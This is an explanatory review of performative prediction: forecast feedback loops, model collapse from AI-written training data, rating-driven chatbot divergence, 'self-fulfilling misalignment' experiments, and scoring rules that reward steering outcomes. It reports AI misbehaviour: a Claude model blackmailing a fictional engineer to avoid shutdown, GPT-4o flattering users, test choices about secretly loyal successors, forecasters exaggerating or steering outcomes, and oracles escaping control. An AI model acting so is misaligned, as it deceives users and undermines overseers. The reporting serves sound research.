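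A 2022 theorem by Adhyyan Narang and colleagues gives the convergence condition for several firms, which is that the squares of their ρ values add up to less than 1. Each firm's ρ must include the data's response to every firm's model. In this example, ρ is about 0.67 for each app, and the squares add up to 2.25. An app that measured only the effect of its own forecasts would get 0.3 and might wrongly conclude that the loop was safe.

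Smaller updates can restore stability, but how small depends on the number of forecasters. If the five apps each move only halfway to the latest outcome, the distance to the stable forecast shrinks by three-quarters every round. With 30 such apps, the combined coefficient is −9, and moving halfway multiplies the distance by four every round. Each app would have to move less than a fifth of the way to restore stability.

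In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, also from 2022, Georgios Piliouras and Fang-Yi Yu proved that forecasters of the same outcome can converge if they update cautiously, but their forecasts can become chaotic if they don't. Chaotic forecasts follow a fixed rule with no randomness, yet a tiny difference at the start eventually leads to a very different path.

A variation on the two-road example shows how adding apps can have this effect. With n drivers on it, road A takes 10 + n/50 minutes and road B takes 20 + n/50. If 750 of 1,000 drivers use A, both roads take 25 minutes and no driver can save time by switching. Drivers without an app split in that proportion out of habit. Each app has 200 followers and sends 70 per cent of them along A on the first day. After that, it cuts the odds of recommending A by about a third for every minute that A was slower than B, and raises them correspondingly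 if A was faster.

| Number of apps | Share of followers sent along A |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Settles at 75% |
| 4 | Ends up alternating between 93% and 57% |
| 5 | Varies irregularly: 70%, 84%, 56%, 96%, 47%, 99%, 64%, 91% |

With five apps, changing the first day's share of drivers on A from 70 to 70.1 per cent makes almost no difference for a week. By the sixteenth update, however, the apps send 52 per cent of drivers along A instead of 71 per cent. Forecasting that day's traffic would require knowing the starting share very precisely.

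Averages would hide the problem. Over the first 16 days, the five apps send an average of 75 per cent of drivers along A, which is exactly the right share, but the daily share is below 50 per cent on some days and 99 per cent on others. A stable mixture of models can have the same weakness, since it only has to do well over the whole record. Traffic would settle again if every app reacted half as strongly, but a company that tested its app alone would have no reason to make that change, because the original rule works well with one app.

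## AI output and user feedback in later training data

Companies build the language model behind a chatbot in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant using example conversations, ratings of its answers and tasks that a computer can check. An earlier model can influence both stages. Its text ends up on web pages that developers collect for the next pretraining run, and developers can use its users' ratings in post-training. It can also reduce how much people write publicly, if they ask a chatbot instead of posting on a forum.

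### How much of the web is AI text

In August 2026, about 24 per cent of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The study sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The share of pages with AI text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 27.5 per cent on the sites with the fewest important links, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6 per cent on the few hundred most central sites. But the central sites hold only 2.7 per cent of pages, so developers can't avoid AI text by relying on them alone.

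In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) put the share at only 10 per cent of English-language pages in July 2026. Both teams used the Open Pangram detector. Bestvater and colleagues counted the pages it flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues also corrected for its mistakes and weighted their sample to represent all pages. Such corrections can change the estimate a lot. For example, a detector that never flagged human text but caught only 42 per cent of AI pages would flag 10 per cent of pages when the true share was 24 per cent.

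Many web pages are older than chatbots, so signs of AI are more common among new pages than across the whole web. Bestvater and colleagues found them in over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an analysis by the company Graphite, which found that about half of new English-language articles were written mainly by AI. That share had barely changed since early 2025.

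### Why rare cases disappear first

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described how models can degrade when each one learns from the output of the one before, which they called model collapse. In one experiment, they trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. When given a passage about medieval architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

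When each model is trained on its predecessor's output, rare subjects disappear first. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and each model is trained on 1,000 sentences from the previous one. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of those sentences mentions the disease. If none does, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can mention it. After ten rounds, the chance that the disease has disappeared is about 84 per cent. A subject that appears in 10 per cent of sentences would almost certainly remain, and its share would typically still be within 3 percentage points of where it started.

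This happens even if no model favours common subjects. The disease's share can rise or fall, and its average across many repetitions of the experiment stays at one in 1,000. But a share that has risen can fall again, and once it reaches zero it stays there. In the Pólya urn, by contrast, every colour survives because the old balls stay in the urn.

Real models also add errors because they may be too simple to represent the data or may fit it imperfectly. Shumailov and colleagues described two stages of collapse. In the early stage, rare cases disappear. By the late stage, the output has little in common with the original data and usually much less variety.

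### How real data limit the drift

Sampling errors also build up in simple averages. Suppose some quantity has a true average of 0 and a variance of 1. The first model estimates the average from 100 real samples, and each later model uses only 100 samples generated around the previous estimate, with the same variance. Each round adds a new random error with a variance of 1/100. After 100 rounds, the variance of the error is 1, so the estimate is no better than a single real observation.

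Now suppose 10 of the 100 samples in each round are real. Only 90 per cent of the old error carries over, which multiplies its variance by 0.9², or 0.81, before the new error is added. The variance levels off at 0.01/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.053.

| Training data in each round | Error variance after 100 rounds | Long-run error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Generated only | 1.00 | Grows without limit |
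| 1% real | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 10% real | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| All real | 0.010 | 0.010 |

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that keeping even 1 per cent real data makes a qualitative difference. Here, the error does stop growing, but at 50 times the level for real data. With 10 per cent real data, the mixture is more accurate than the 10 real samples alone, which would give a variance of 0.1. The generated samples help because they preserve some of what earlier models learned from real data.

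Developers can also keep their old data and add to it in each round instead of replacing it. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2024. If the first 100 samples are real and every later batch of 100 is generated, the second batch makes up half the pool, the third makes up a third, and so on. The variance of the error is then 0.01 × (1 + ¼ + 1/9 + …), which never exceeds 0.017. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that the error has a similar limit in linear regression, and found in experiments that accumulating data also prevented collapse in language models and in generators of images and molecules. Also in 2024, Quentin Bertrand and colleagues proved that models retrained on a mixture of real and generated data stay close to the real data if the first model is good enough and the share of real data is large enough.

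Hardt applies the idea of a stable signal to this loop, treating real text as the signal. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so each model reproduces its training data exactly. A model trained only on its predecessor's output would then be identical to that predecessor, and the models would not collapse. The damage in Shumailov's experiments therefore came from limited samples and imperfect fitting, which are unavoidable in practice.

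In Hardt's model, if a share r of a round's data is real, that round multiplies the distance from the real distribution by 1 − r. The share can fall over time and the distance will still approach zero, as long as the shares, added up over all rounds, grow without limit. With real shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the fraction of the original distance that remains is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × …, which approaches zero. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the distance never falls below half its original value.

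Hardt's results also show a drawback of keeping old data. Suppose the first model is wrong and 10 per cent of each new batch is real. If developers train only on the latest batch, the error halves in about seven rounds. If they train on all the data so far, the error after t rounds is roughly proportional to 1/t^0.1, so the total number of rounds must grow about 1,000-fold for the error to halve. Keeping old data protects a model from random errors but also preserves any mistakes in that data. Old human writing may therefore work very well for keeping a model's grammar stable but poorly for facts that have changed.

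### Why researchers disagree about the danger

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites both evidence that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse and a proof that enough real data keeps models stable. These findings can both be true because researchers define "collapse" differently. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as a model's error being significantly larger than it would be with the same amount of real data. By that definition, the estimate based on 10 per cent real data has collapsed, since its error variance is five times as high as with real data only. But the estimate is also stable, because its error will not grow with further rounds.

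Similarly, *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a result called "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can halt a model's improvement. In a simple average, for example, if one sample in 1,000 comes from a source that is too high by 1, the estimate is too high by 0.001, however many samples there are. Beyond about a million samples, the random error is smaller than this bias, so collecting more of the same data hardly improves the estimate, though it doesn't make it worse.

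### When models exaggerate what they learn

More real data are needed if each model exaggerates a bias in its training data. Suppose each model multiplies the bias by 1.2, and the real data have none. If r is again the share of real data, each round multiplies the bias by 1.2(1 − r), so the bias shrinks only if r is more than one sixth. With 10 per cent real data, it grows by 8 per cent a round and is ten times as large after 30 rounds. With 20 per cent, it shrinks by 4 per cent a round. The network in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with sad and happy faces multiplied a bias by about five. If every round did the same, about 80 per cent of the data would have to be real to stop the bias from growing.

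The 10 per cent of fresh data that was enough for the average is not a general rule. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) tested diffusion models, which are often used to generate images, on artificial data. Their output became more and more scattered with 10 per cent fresh data but stayed stable with 90 per cent. Errors can therefore make the output too varied as well as too uniform.

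In 2023, Rohan Taori and Tatsunori Hashimoto studied when such loops amplify a bias. They found that a loop is more stable if a model's outputs have the same proportions as its training data, as random samples would. Suppose 60 per cent of sentences about cooks call the cook "she". A model that chooses words in these proportions writes "she" 60 per cent of the time, so adding its text to the next training set leaves that share unchanged. A model that always chooses the most likely word writes "she" every time. If half the next training set is real text and half is this model's output, the share rises to 80 per cent and stays there, because the next model also writes "she" every time. With 10 per cent real text, the share would be 96 per cent.

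A setting that makes each answer more predictable can therefore make the next training set more biased. Taori and Hashimoto tested their theory on image classification, labelling people's roles in pictures, and text generation.

### Filtering AI text, or adding it on purpose

Developers have taken opposite approaches to AI text in pretraining. Microsoft (2026) trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model on 30 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words, and used no text that it had generated with language models. It also tried to remove AI text from the material it collected. This is difficult because the collection is so large. Filters for unwanted material, such as adult content and piracy, removed a third of the web pages but still left 794 billion (Microsoft, quoted in Willison, 2026).

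The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model whose developers deliberately included synthetic data among its 8.2 trillion training tokens. They generated some of these data with stronger open models, so the model was not trained only on its own output. Developers who generate text themselves know where it came from and can choose what to keep, which is much harder with text from an unknown web page.

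Ordinary quality filters sometimes miss generated text, even when it is nonsense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of meaningless text. When the researchers ran archived maze pages through the filters for FineWeb, a public training dataset, 3 per cent passed. Two of the web crawls used to build FineWeb had captured 36 maze pages, and the researchers found one of these in the dataset. FineWeb's language filter had rated it as English with 98.5 per cent confidence.

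Some bad text may do little harm. Mohri and Duchi (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that large models with enough training did best with no filter, and could tolerate random strings and documents with shuffled words. But a model can easily learn to tell shuffled words from normal sentences, while fluent AI text with a slight bias is harder to tell from human writing, so these experiments don't show that it is equally harmless.

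### Ratings from like-minded users

Users' ratings can change a model more directly than the web pages they publish. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users excessively. The company had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

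Ratings could also make competing chatbots diverge if different people use them. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility for US politics. The feedback loop can sustain itself only if people choose chatbots partly on political grounds, their ratings change the chatbots' answers, and users respond to those changes when they next choose a chatbot.

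In an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The difference between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in a later task, where the researchers paid participants for accurate answers.

To test the effect of ratings, Törnberg and colleagues made two copies of each of three open models. They trained one copy on simulated ratings, 90 per cent from Democrats and 10 per cent from Republicans, and the other on ratings with those shares reversed. They then asked both copies 160 new survey questions on which the parties disagree strongly. Averaged over five runs, the two copies chose different answers to 40.9 per cent of the questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1 per cent for Mistral-7B. In every run, the copy trained on mostly Democratic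 ratings gave answers that were more popular with Democrats. Qwen's copies also differed on 39.8 per cent of questions from subject areas that the researchers had left out of the ratings, though the other models' results were less consistent.

Random variation in training may explain some of these differences, because the researchers didn't compare two copies trained on the same mixture of ratings. The closest comparison is a smaller experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B. Its two copies differed on 3.8 per cent of questions when both were trained on ratings from the general population, and on 31.9 per cent when their ratings came from separate audiences. Drawing half the ratings from the general population reduced the difference to 16.9 per cent.

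The simulated ratings were also more partisan than real ones would be, because every simulated Democrat preferred the answer that most Democrats chose in a survey, even if the split was only 55 to 45 per cent. The amount of training also mattered, and with a gentler method the copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Mistral-7B differed on less than 4 per cent of questions.

### When the chatbots would keep moving apart

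Törnberg and colleagues then simulated 5,000 users and four chatbots, each with a position between −1 (left) and 1 (right). Users tend to choose a chatbot close to their own position, and α measures how strongly they do so. After each round, a chatbot at position z moves to

z + η(f − z) − λz,

where f is the average position in its users' feedback, η is how strongly it responds to that feedback, and λ is a pull towards the centre.

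A simpler version shows when the gap grows. Suppose there are two chatbots, one at −z and one at z, and half the users are at −0.4 and half at 0.4.

1. By the paper's choice rule, the probability that a user chooses the nearer chatbot is 1/(1 + e^(−2αz)), which is about ½ + αz/2 when z is small.
2. The average user of the right-hand chatbot is therefore at about 0.4αz.
3. Putting this in place of f, the chatbot moves away from the centre if 0.4α is greater than 1 + λ/η.

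The main simulation uses η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, so the gap grows if α is above 3. When α is 4, the gap grows by about 2 per cent a round at first. It stops growing when the chatbots are about 0.26 from the centre and 89 per cent of each chatbot's users come from the nearer group. That share is close to the 90 per cent in the training experiment. When α is 2, the chatbots drift back together. Raising λ to 0.05 raises the threshold for α to 5. Training every chatbot on the same pooled feedback removes the loop.

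It is unclear which side of the threshold real users are on. The experiment with people doesn't determine α, because the same choices could reflect strong reactions to small political differences or weak reactions to large ones. Törnberg and colleagues combine the two measured gaps between the parties with two guesses about how different the chatbots seemed, and get values of about 1.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 4.0. Only the highest is above 3, and the main simulation uses that value. However, 71 per cent of participants returned to a model they had preferred before, and in the simulation such habits help the chatbots move apart. Nobody has yet tested whether users would notice the differences the ratings produced and switch chatbots because of them.

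A single chatbot could instead learn to tell each user what that user wants to hear. When Törnberg and colleagues labelled each rating with the user's party, Mistral-7B learned to give Democrats and Republicans different answers on 19 to 24 per cent of questions, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did so on 3 to 4 per cent. This could reduce the pressure for chatbots to separate, but someone who compared only their answers to anonymous users would not see that Democrats and Republicans get different answers.

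### People who stop posting

Chatbots can also make human writing scarcer. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs reported in 2024 that activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell by 25 per cent within six months of ChatGPT's release. They measured the fall relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and to mathematics forums, where it was less useful. The fall was larger for widely used programming languages. The quality of posts, as judged by other users, didn't change significantly, so the site was losing good posts as well as bad ones.

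The effect varies between communities. In 2024, Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen also reported a fall in participation on Stack Overflow, but not in programming communities on Reddit, where social ties may give people another reason to take part. On Wikipedia, Liang Lyu and colleagues reported in 2025 that editing fell more for new, popular articles that resembled what ChatGPT could write than for other articles.

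Even a modest fall in how much people write could destabilise a loop that is close to its limit. In the example where each model multiplies a bias by 1.2, the bias shrinks only if people write more than one sixth of new pages. If they write 20 pages for every 80 written by AI, it shrinks. If people then write a quarter less and AI output stays the same, their share falls to 15 pages out of 95, or 15.8 per cent, and the bias grows even though the models haven't changed.

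An average share can also hide gaps. Hardt's results require every relevant context to keep appearing in the data. If programmers take all their questions about a new programming tool to chatbots, there may be almost no public human answers about it, even if plenty of old text about other tools remains. Some of what they would have posted still exists in private chats, but only the company that runs the chatbot can learn from those conversations.

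### Can stories about bad AI make AI behave badly?

The web contains many predictions about AI, from novels about murderous computers to research on how AI might deceive people. A model trained on this text could learn that AI assistants behave badly, and then behave that way when told it is one. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Misalignment means acting against the intentions of the people an AI is supposed to serve.

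In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, which showed AIs behaving badly for one version and well for the other. The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good action and a bad one in various situations. In one situation, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. There were two sets of questions, and the synthetic documents covered situations only from the first.

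| Training text | Bad choices, first set | Bad choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would make a bad choice half the time, so 45 and 51 per cent don't indicate a strong preference for misbehaviour. The documents about bad AI had a small effect on the first set of questions and none on the second. Filtering out discussion of AI had a larger effect, but it removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, including neutral text about AI, so negative predictions may not have caused all of the difference. The evidence is strongest for the opposite effect, that descriptions of good behaviour make good behaviour more likely.

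Changing the added documents from all good to all bad raised the share of bad choices by 42 percentage points in the first set and 34 in the second, which gives a feedback coefficient, b, of roughly 0.42 or 0.34. If people described each new model's behaviour accurately, and their descriptions influenced the next model this strongly, the loop would settle.

After post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made bad choices 34 per cent of the time in the first set, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on documents about good AI. But the model trained on documents about bad AI now behaved better than the ordinary one, the reverse of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training. Adding the documents about good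 AI lowered average scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. According to the team's online summary of *Alignment Pretraining*, further training on harmless data moved the models back towards their earlier rates of bad choices.

The effect was weaker in a more capable model. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI trained a model similar to its o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents and then taught it to reason. The documents still had the expected effect on the multiple-choice questions, though a smaller one. In tests where the model acted as an agent, it behaved similarly on average whether it had been trained on documents about good AI, documents about bad AI or no extra documents. In one of the chat tests, the model trained on documents about bad AI behaved better than the one trained on documents about good AI. OpenAI left out safety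 training to isolate the documents' effect, so the experiment doesn't show how the two would combine.

Anthropic had more success with a different set of documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why an earlier Claude model would blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. They think its safety training covered ordinary chats but few situations where it could act on its own, so it treated the test as a dramatic story and defaulted to behaving like AIs in fiction. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the test wasn't named Claude. Training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's written principles cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

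This doesn't prove that fiction caused the blackmail, since good examples could reduce it whatever the cause. In the same study, post-training on 85 million tokens of carefully written responses to scenarios like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour from 22 to about 1 per cent. Post-training on only 3 million tokens of chats in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas worked equally well.

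The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that pretraining has only a minority influence on how an AI behaves, and that anything one person writes about AI risk is "a drop in the ocean". Some readers replied that an AI may still fall back on characters from pretraining in situations that post-training doesn't cover, which is also Anthropic's explanation for the blackmail. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of documents, a million times the length of a 5,500-token essay, which supports the group's point about individual writers. But the amount of text needed depends on when a model learns from it. Anthropic significantly reduced misbehaviour by training a model on 14 million tokens of stories, the length of about 2,500 such essays, after ordinary pretraining.

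## When a forecaster rewarded for accuracy gains by changing the outcome

A forecaster can reduce errors by fitting the world as it is, or by changing it into one that is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first learning and the second steering. If φ is the model now in use and θ is a possible replacement, they split θ's performative risk into two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

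Learning reduces the first term, which is the new model's loss on today's data. The bracket is the change in that loss after the new model shifts the data, and steering makes this change negative.

In the invented hospital that withheld treatment from patients with poor forecasts, steering accounted for all the improvement. The expected squared error fell from 0.225, when everyone got treatment, to 0.185 after retraining. On the earlier data, the retrained model's error would have been 0.245, so it fitted those patients worse than the original model did. Withholding treatment then lowered its error by 0.06, to 0.185.

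The hospital can't tell any of this from the final score of 0.185, because a new blood test that sorted patients more sharply could lower the error to the same figure without changing who survived. It could test each new model on old data before acting on its predictions, but a later change in the error might also come from new drugs or a different mix of patients. A forecaster with little performative power can't steer outcomes much.

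### Retraining that ends at the worst model

Ordinary retraining only learns from the data and doesn't try to influence it, but it can also produce bad results. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example where retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. The loss in this example is −βθz + γθ²/2, where θ is the model's parameter and every data point z equals εθ.

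Suppose θ is how heavily a company promotes a product, from 0 to 1, and z is the demand this creates. If β and γ are both 1, the company earns θz and spends θ²/2, so its loss is θ²/2 − θz. With ε = 0.8, demand is 0.8θ. If the company treats the latest demand as fixed, its best level of promotion is θ = z.

| Round | Promotion | Demand | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
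| 3 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Eventually | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The feedback ratio ρ is 0.8, so the theorem guarantees that retraining converges, but each round makes the company worse off. The performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ)θ², or −0.3θ² here, which is highest at the stable model, θ = 0. This happens whenever ρ is between ½ and 1. If ρ is below ½, the stable model is the best one. The earlier limit on the distance between the stable and optimal models doesn't rule out any value of θ here, because the limit is 1.6 and the whole range of θ is only 1.

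Miller and colleagues also prove that ρ = ½ is a more general threshold. At or below it, the performative risk is convex, so a search that always moves downhill can find the best model. This also requires, roughly, that a model halfway between two others doesn't produce data that are harder to predict than an equal mixture of the data from those two. They suggest first estimating how the data respond and then calculating the best model. A company that had tried two levels of promotion could work out that demand is 0.8θ, see that full promotion gives the best result, and then deliberately steer demand by choosing it.

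### Forecasts that pass every test

A forecaster could aim for forecasts that nobody can distinguish from the truth. Perdomo defines this with a set of tests, each checking whether forecasts and outcomes agree on average for some kind of case, such as young borrowers with a predicted default rate near 20 per cent. He shows that it is always possible to efficiently find forecasts that pass all the tests, however abruptly people respond to them. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

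One suitable method adds up its past errors before each forecast, giving more weight to those from cases and forecasts similar to the current one. It then looks for a forecast that makes this weighted sum zero. The tests that forecasts must pass have to be demanding. If forecasts only have to match outcomes on average, the method forecasts 1 whenever past outcomes have exceeded past forecasts and 0 when they have fallen short, which gets the average right but makes the individual forecasts useless.

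Passing demanding tests doesn't guarantee useful forecasts either. In Perdomo's example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and one point below it otherwise. Mixing forecasts of 50 per cent and very slightly more passes every continuous test to within a tiny error, but the expected squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible. Forecasting 0 per cent makes the chance 1 per cent, and forecasting 100 per cent makes it 99 per cent, so either forecast has an expected squared error of only 0.01.

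Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them. But a forecast of 0 almost rules the event out and a forecast of 1 almost guarantees it, even though both have the same performative risk. If the event is a borrower's default, it matters a great deal to the borrower which forecast the bank announces.

### Which of two true forecasts scores better?

A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the forecast and the outcome. It is proper if an honest forecast always earns the highest expected score when the forecast can't affect the outcome, and strictly proper if every other forecast earns less. The Brier score, which is the squared error with a minus sign, is strictly proper. If the forecast is p and the true chance is q, the expected squared error is

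(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and the second how unpredictable the event is. If q is fixed, the forecaster can reduce only the first part, by reporting p = q. If the forecast influences q, the forecaster can also gain by making the event more predictable.

Suppose a newspaper forecasts the chance of a run on a bank. If the forecast is below 50 per cent, most depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 5 per cent. Otherwise they panic and the chance is 95 per cent. Forecasts of 5 and 95 per cent would each match the chance they produce, and each has an expected squared error of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The newspaper therefore gets the same expected Brier score whether its forecast makes a run unlikely or very likely.

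A small change can break the tie in favour of the harmful forecast. If there is still a 10 per cent chance of a run when depositors are calm, an honest forecast of 10 per cent has an expected error of 0.09 under the Brier score. A forecaster rewarded on that score does better by announcing 95 per cent and causing a panic.

A different proper rule could favour the low forecast. Under one such rule, an honest forecast of p scores (1 − p)³ on average, which is 0.86 for 5 per cent and almost nothing for 95 per cent. But someone has to decide beforehand that a run is the worse outcome. No proper rule can give the highest expected score to a correct forecast that lies between two others, because the expected score for an honest forecast is a convex function of the forecast, so it is always higher at one of the ends.

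### How influence rewards exaggeration

In the newspaper example, a forecaster gains nothing by lying, because the chance of a run is constant on each side of the cutoff. When the chance responds more smoothly to the forecast, lying usually improves the score. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any strictly proper scoring rule and any correct forecast strictly between 0 and 1, some response exists under which another forecast scores better. This is true even if the response is weak enough for only one forecast to be correct.

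The Brier score shows why. Let b be the slope of the response at the best-scoring forecast. If that forecast is strictly between 0 and 1, setting the derivative of the expected error to zero gives

p − q = b(p − ½).

The forecast is honest only if b is 0 or p is exactly ½. With positive feedback, the forecaster gains by exaggerating, as in the coin example. Since p differs from ½ by at most ½, the error is at most half the slope. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that if the response varies smoothly and at random, there is zero probability that the best-scoring forecast is both honest and strictly between 0 and 1.

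For the response R(ŷ) = 0.3 + 0.5ŷ, the honest forecast is 60 per cent, with an expected squared error of 0.24. The expected squared error for any forecast ŷ is 0.3 − 0.1ŷ, so forecasting 100 per cent scores best. The event then happens 80 per cent of the time and the error is 0.20. The forecast is 20 points too high, close to the limit of 25.

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which the chance of a bank run follows a curve as the forecast rises, and forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each match the resulting chance. Under the Brier score, the forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent each have an expected error of 0.09. A forecast of 100 per cent raises the chance of a run to 94.6 per cent and has an expected error of 0.054, so it scores better than all three correct forecasts.

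A different scoring rule can reduce the inaccuracy. The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, limits it to about 0.22 times the slope instead of half. When there are only two outcomes, a rule can make the error as small as desired, but only by penalizing the same mistake much more at some forecasts than at others. One such rule increases the penalty for inaccuracy exponentially with the forecast. To keep the error within one percentage point when b is 0.5, it must penalize a small mistake near 67 per cent about 4,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near 50 per cent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has a similar problem.

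With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength. The proven lower bound on this error is small, about 0.013 times the slope when influence is weak. Typical errors under the Brier score were larger. In 948 simulations with five outcomes and random linear responses, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, the same as moving about 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another.

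These results describe a forecaster who takes the effect of the forecast into account. Ordinary retraining fits each new forecast to the latest outcomes as if they were fixed, so if it settles, it settles on an honest forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes how steering could still arise. A model might learn to compare possible forecasts by their expected score, or a model trained on historical data might start doing so once it can affect events. Competition could also select for steering without any model planning it. If a company tries several models on the event above and keeps the most accurate, it will choose one that always forecasts 80 per cent, with an error of 0.22, over an honest one with an error of 0.24.

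### AI systems that only answer questions

AI safety researchers discussed this problem before the field of performative prediction existed. One proposal for controlling a very capable AI is to build it as an oracle, which only answers questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) points out that an oracle can still affect the world through its answers. As a worst case, the paper assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it.

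Even an oracle that never lies may have to choose between self-fulfilling forecasts. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes give the example of a trusted oracle whose forecast of rising share prices would make people buy and whose forecast of falling prices would make them sell. Either forecast would come true. Asking the oracle to choose the one that is better for humanity would require specifying human values, a difficulty oracles were supposed to avoid. Rubi and Johannes would prefer an oracle that ignores the consequences of its answers, but they don't know how to train one reliably.

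Their most extreme worry is that the most predictable world might be one without living people. An oracle would need enormous influence to bring that about, while the bank example requires only that depositors believe a newspaper.

### Forecasts that depend on a decision

One remedy is to forecast what would happen under each possible action. Suppose a large Covid outbreak is certain without social distancing, which always prevents it, and the government introduces distancing if the forecast chance of an outbreak is above 50 per cent. No single forecast can come true, because a high one prevents the outbreak and a low one allows it. But the pair "100 per cent without distancing, 0 per cent with it" is correct whatever the government does. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) use this example in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*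 and show that the approach works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. It could fail if the forecast also frightened people into staying at home without being told to.

Conditional forecasts give forecasters a new way to mislead, because nobody can check the forecast for the action not taken. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, one action succeeds 50 per cent of the time and another 25 per cent. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker chooses the first, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the first succeeds only 20 per cent of the time but reports the second accurately, the decision-maker chooses the second. The expected squared error falls to 0.19, but the chance of success halves.

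Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent a forecaster from gaining by changing the outcome. In 2011, Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed that the decision-maker should sometimes choose other actions at random and divide each score by the probability of the action taken. The score for an action with a 1 per cent chance would be multiplied by 100 if that action were chosen, so lying about it would lower the forecaster's expected score. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to an action they believe is bad, and that very small probabilities require a lot of data.

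Boeken and colleagues suggest estimating the unpredictable part of the error, q(1 − q), from repeated cases and subtracting it. The forecaster then gains nothing from pushing people towards a predictable action. But the method doesn't penalise lying about the rejected action, and it needs at least two comparable outcomes for each action. A hospital might have thousands of comparable outcomes, but a particular bank fails only once. Self-fulfilling forecasts of 5 and 95 per cent for a bank run would also both earn a perfect score.

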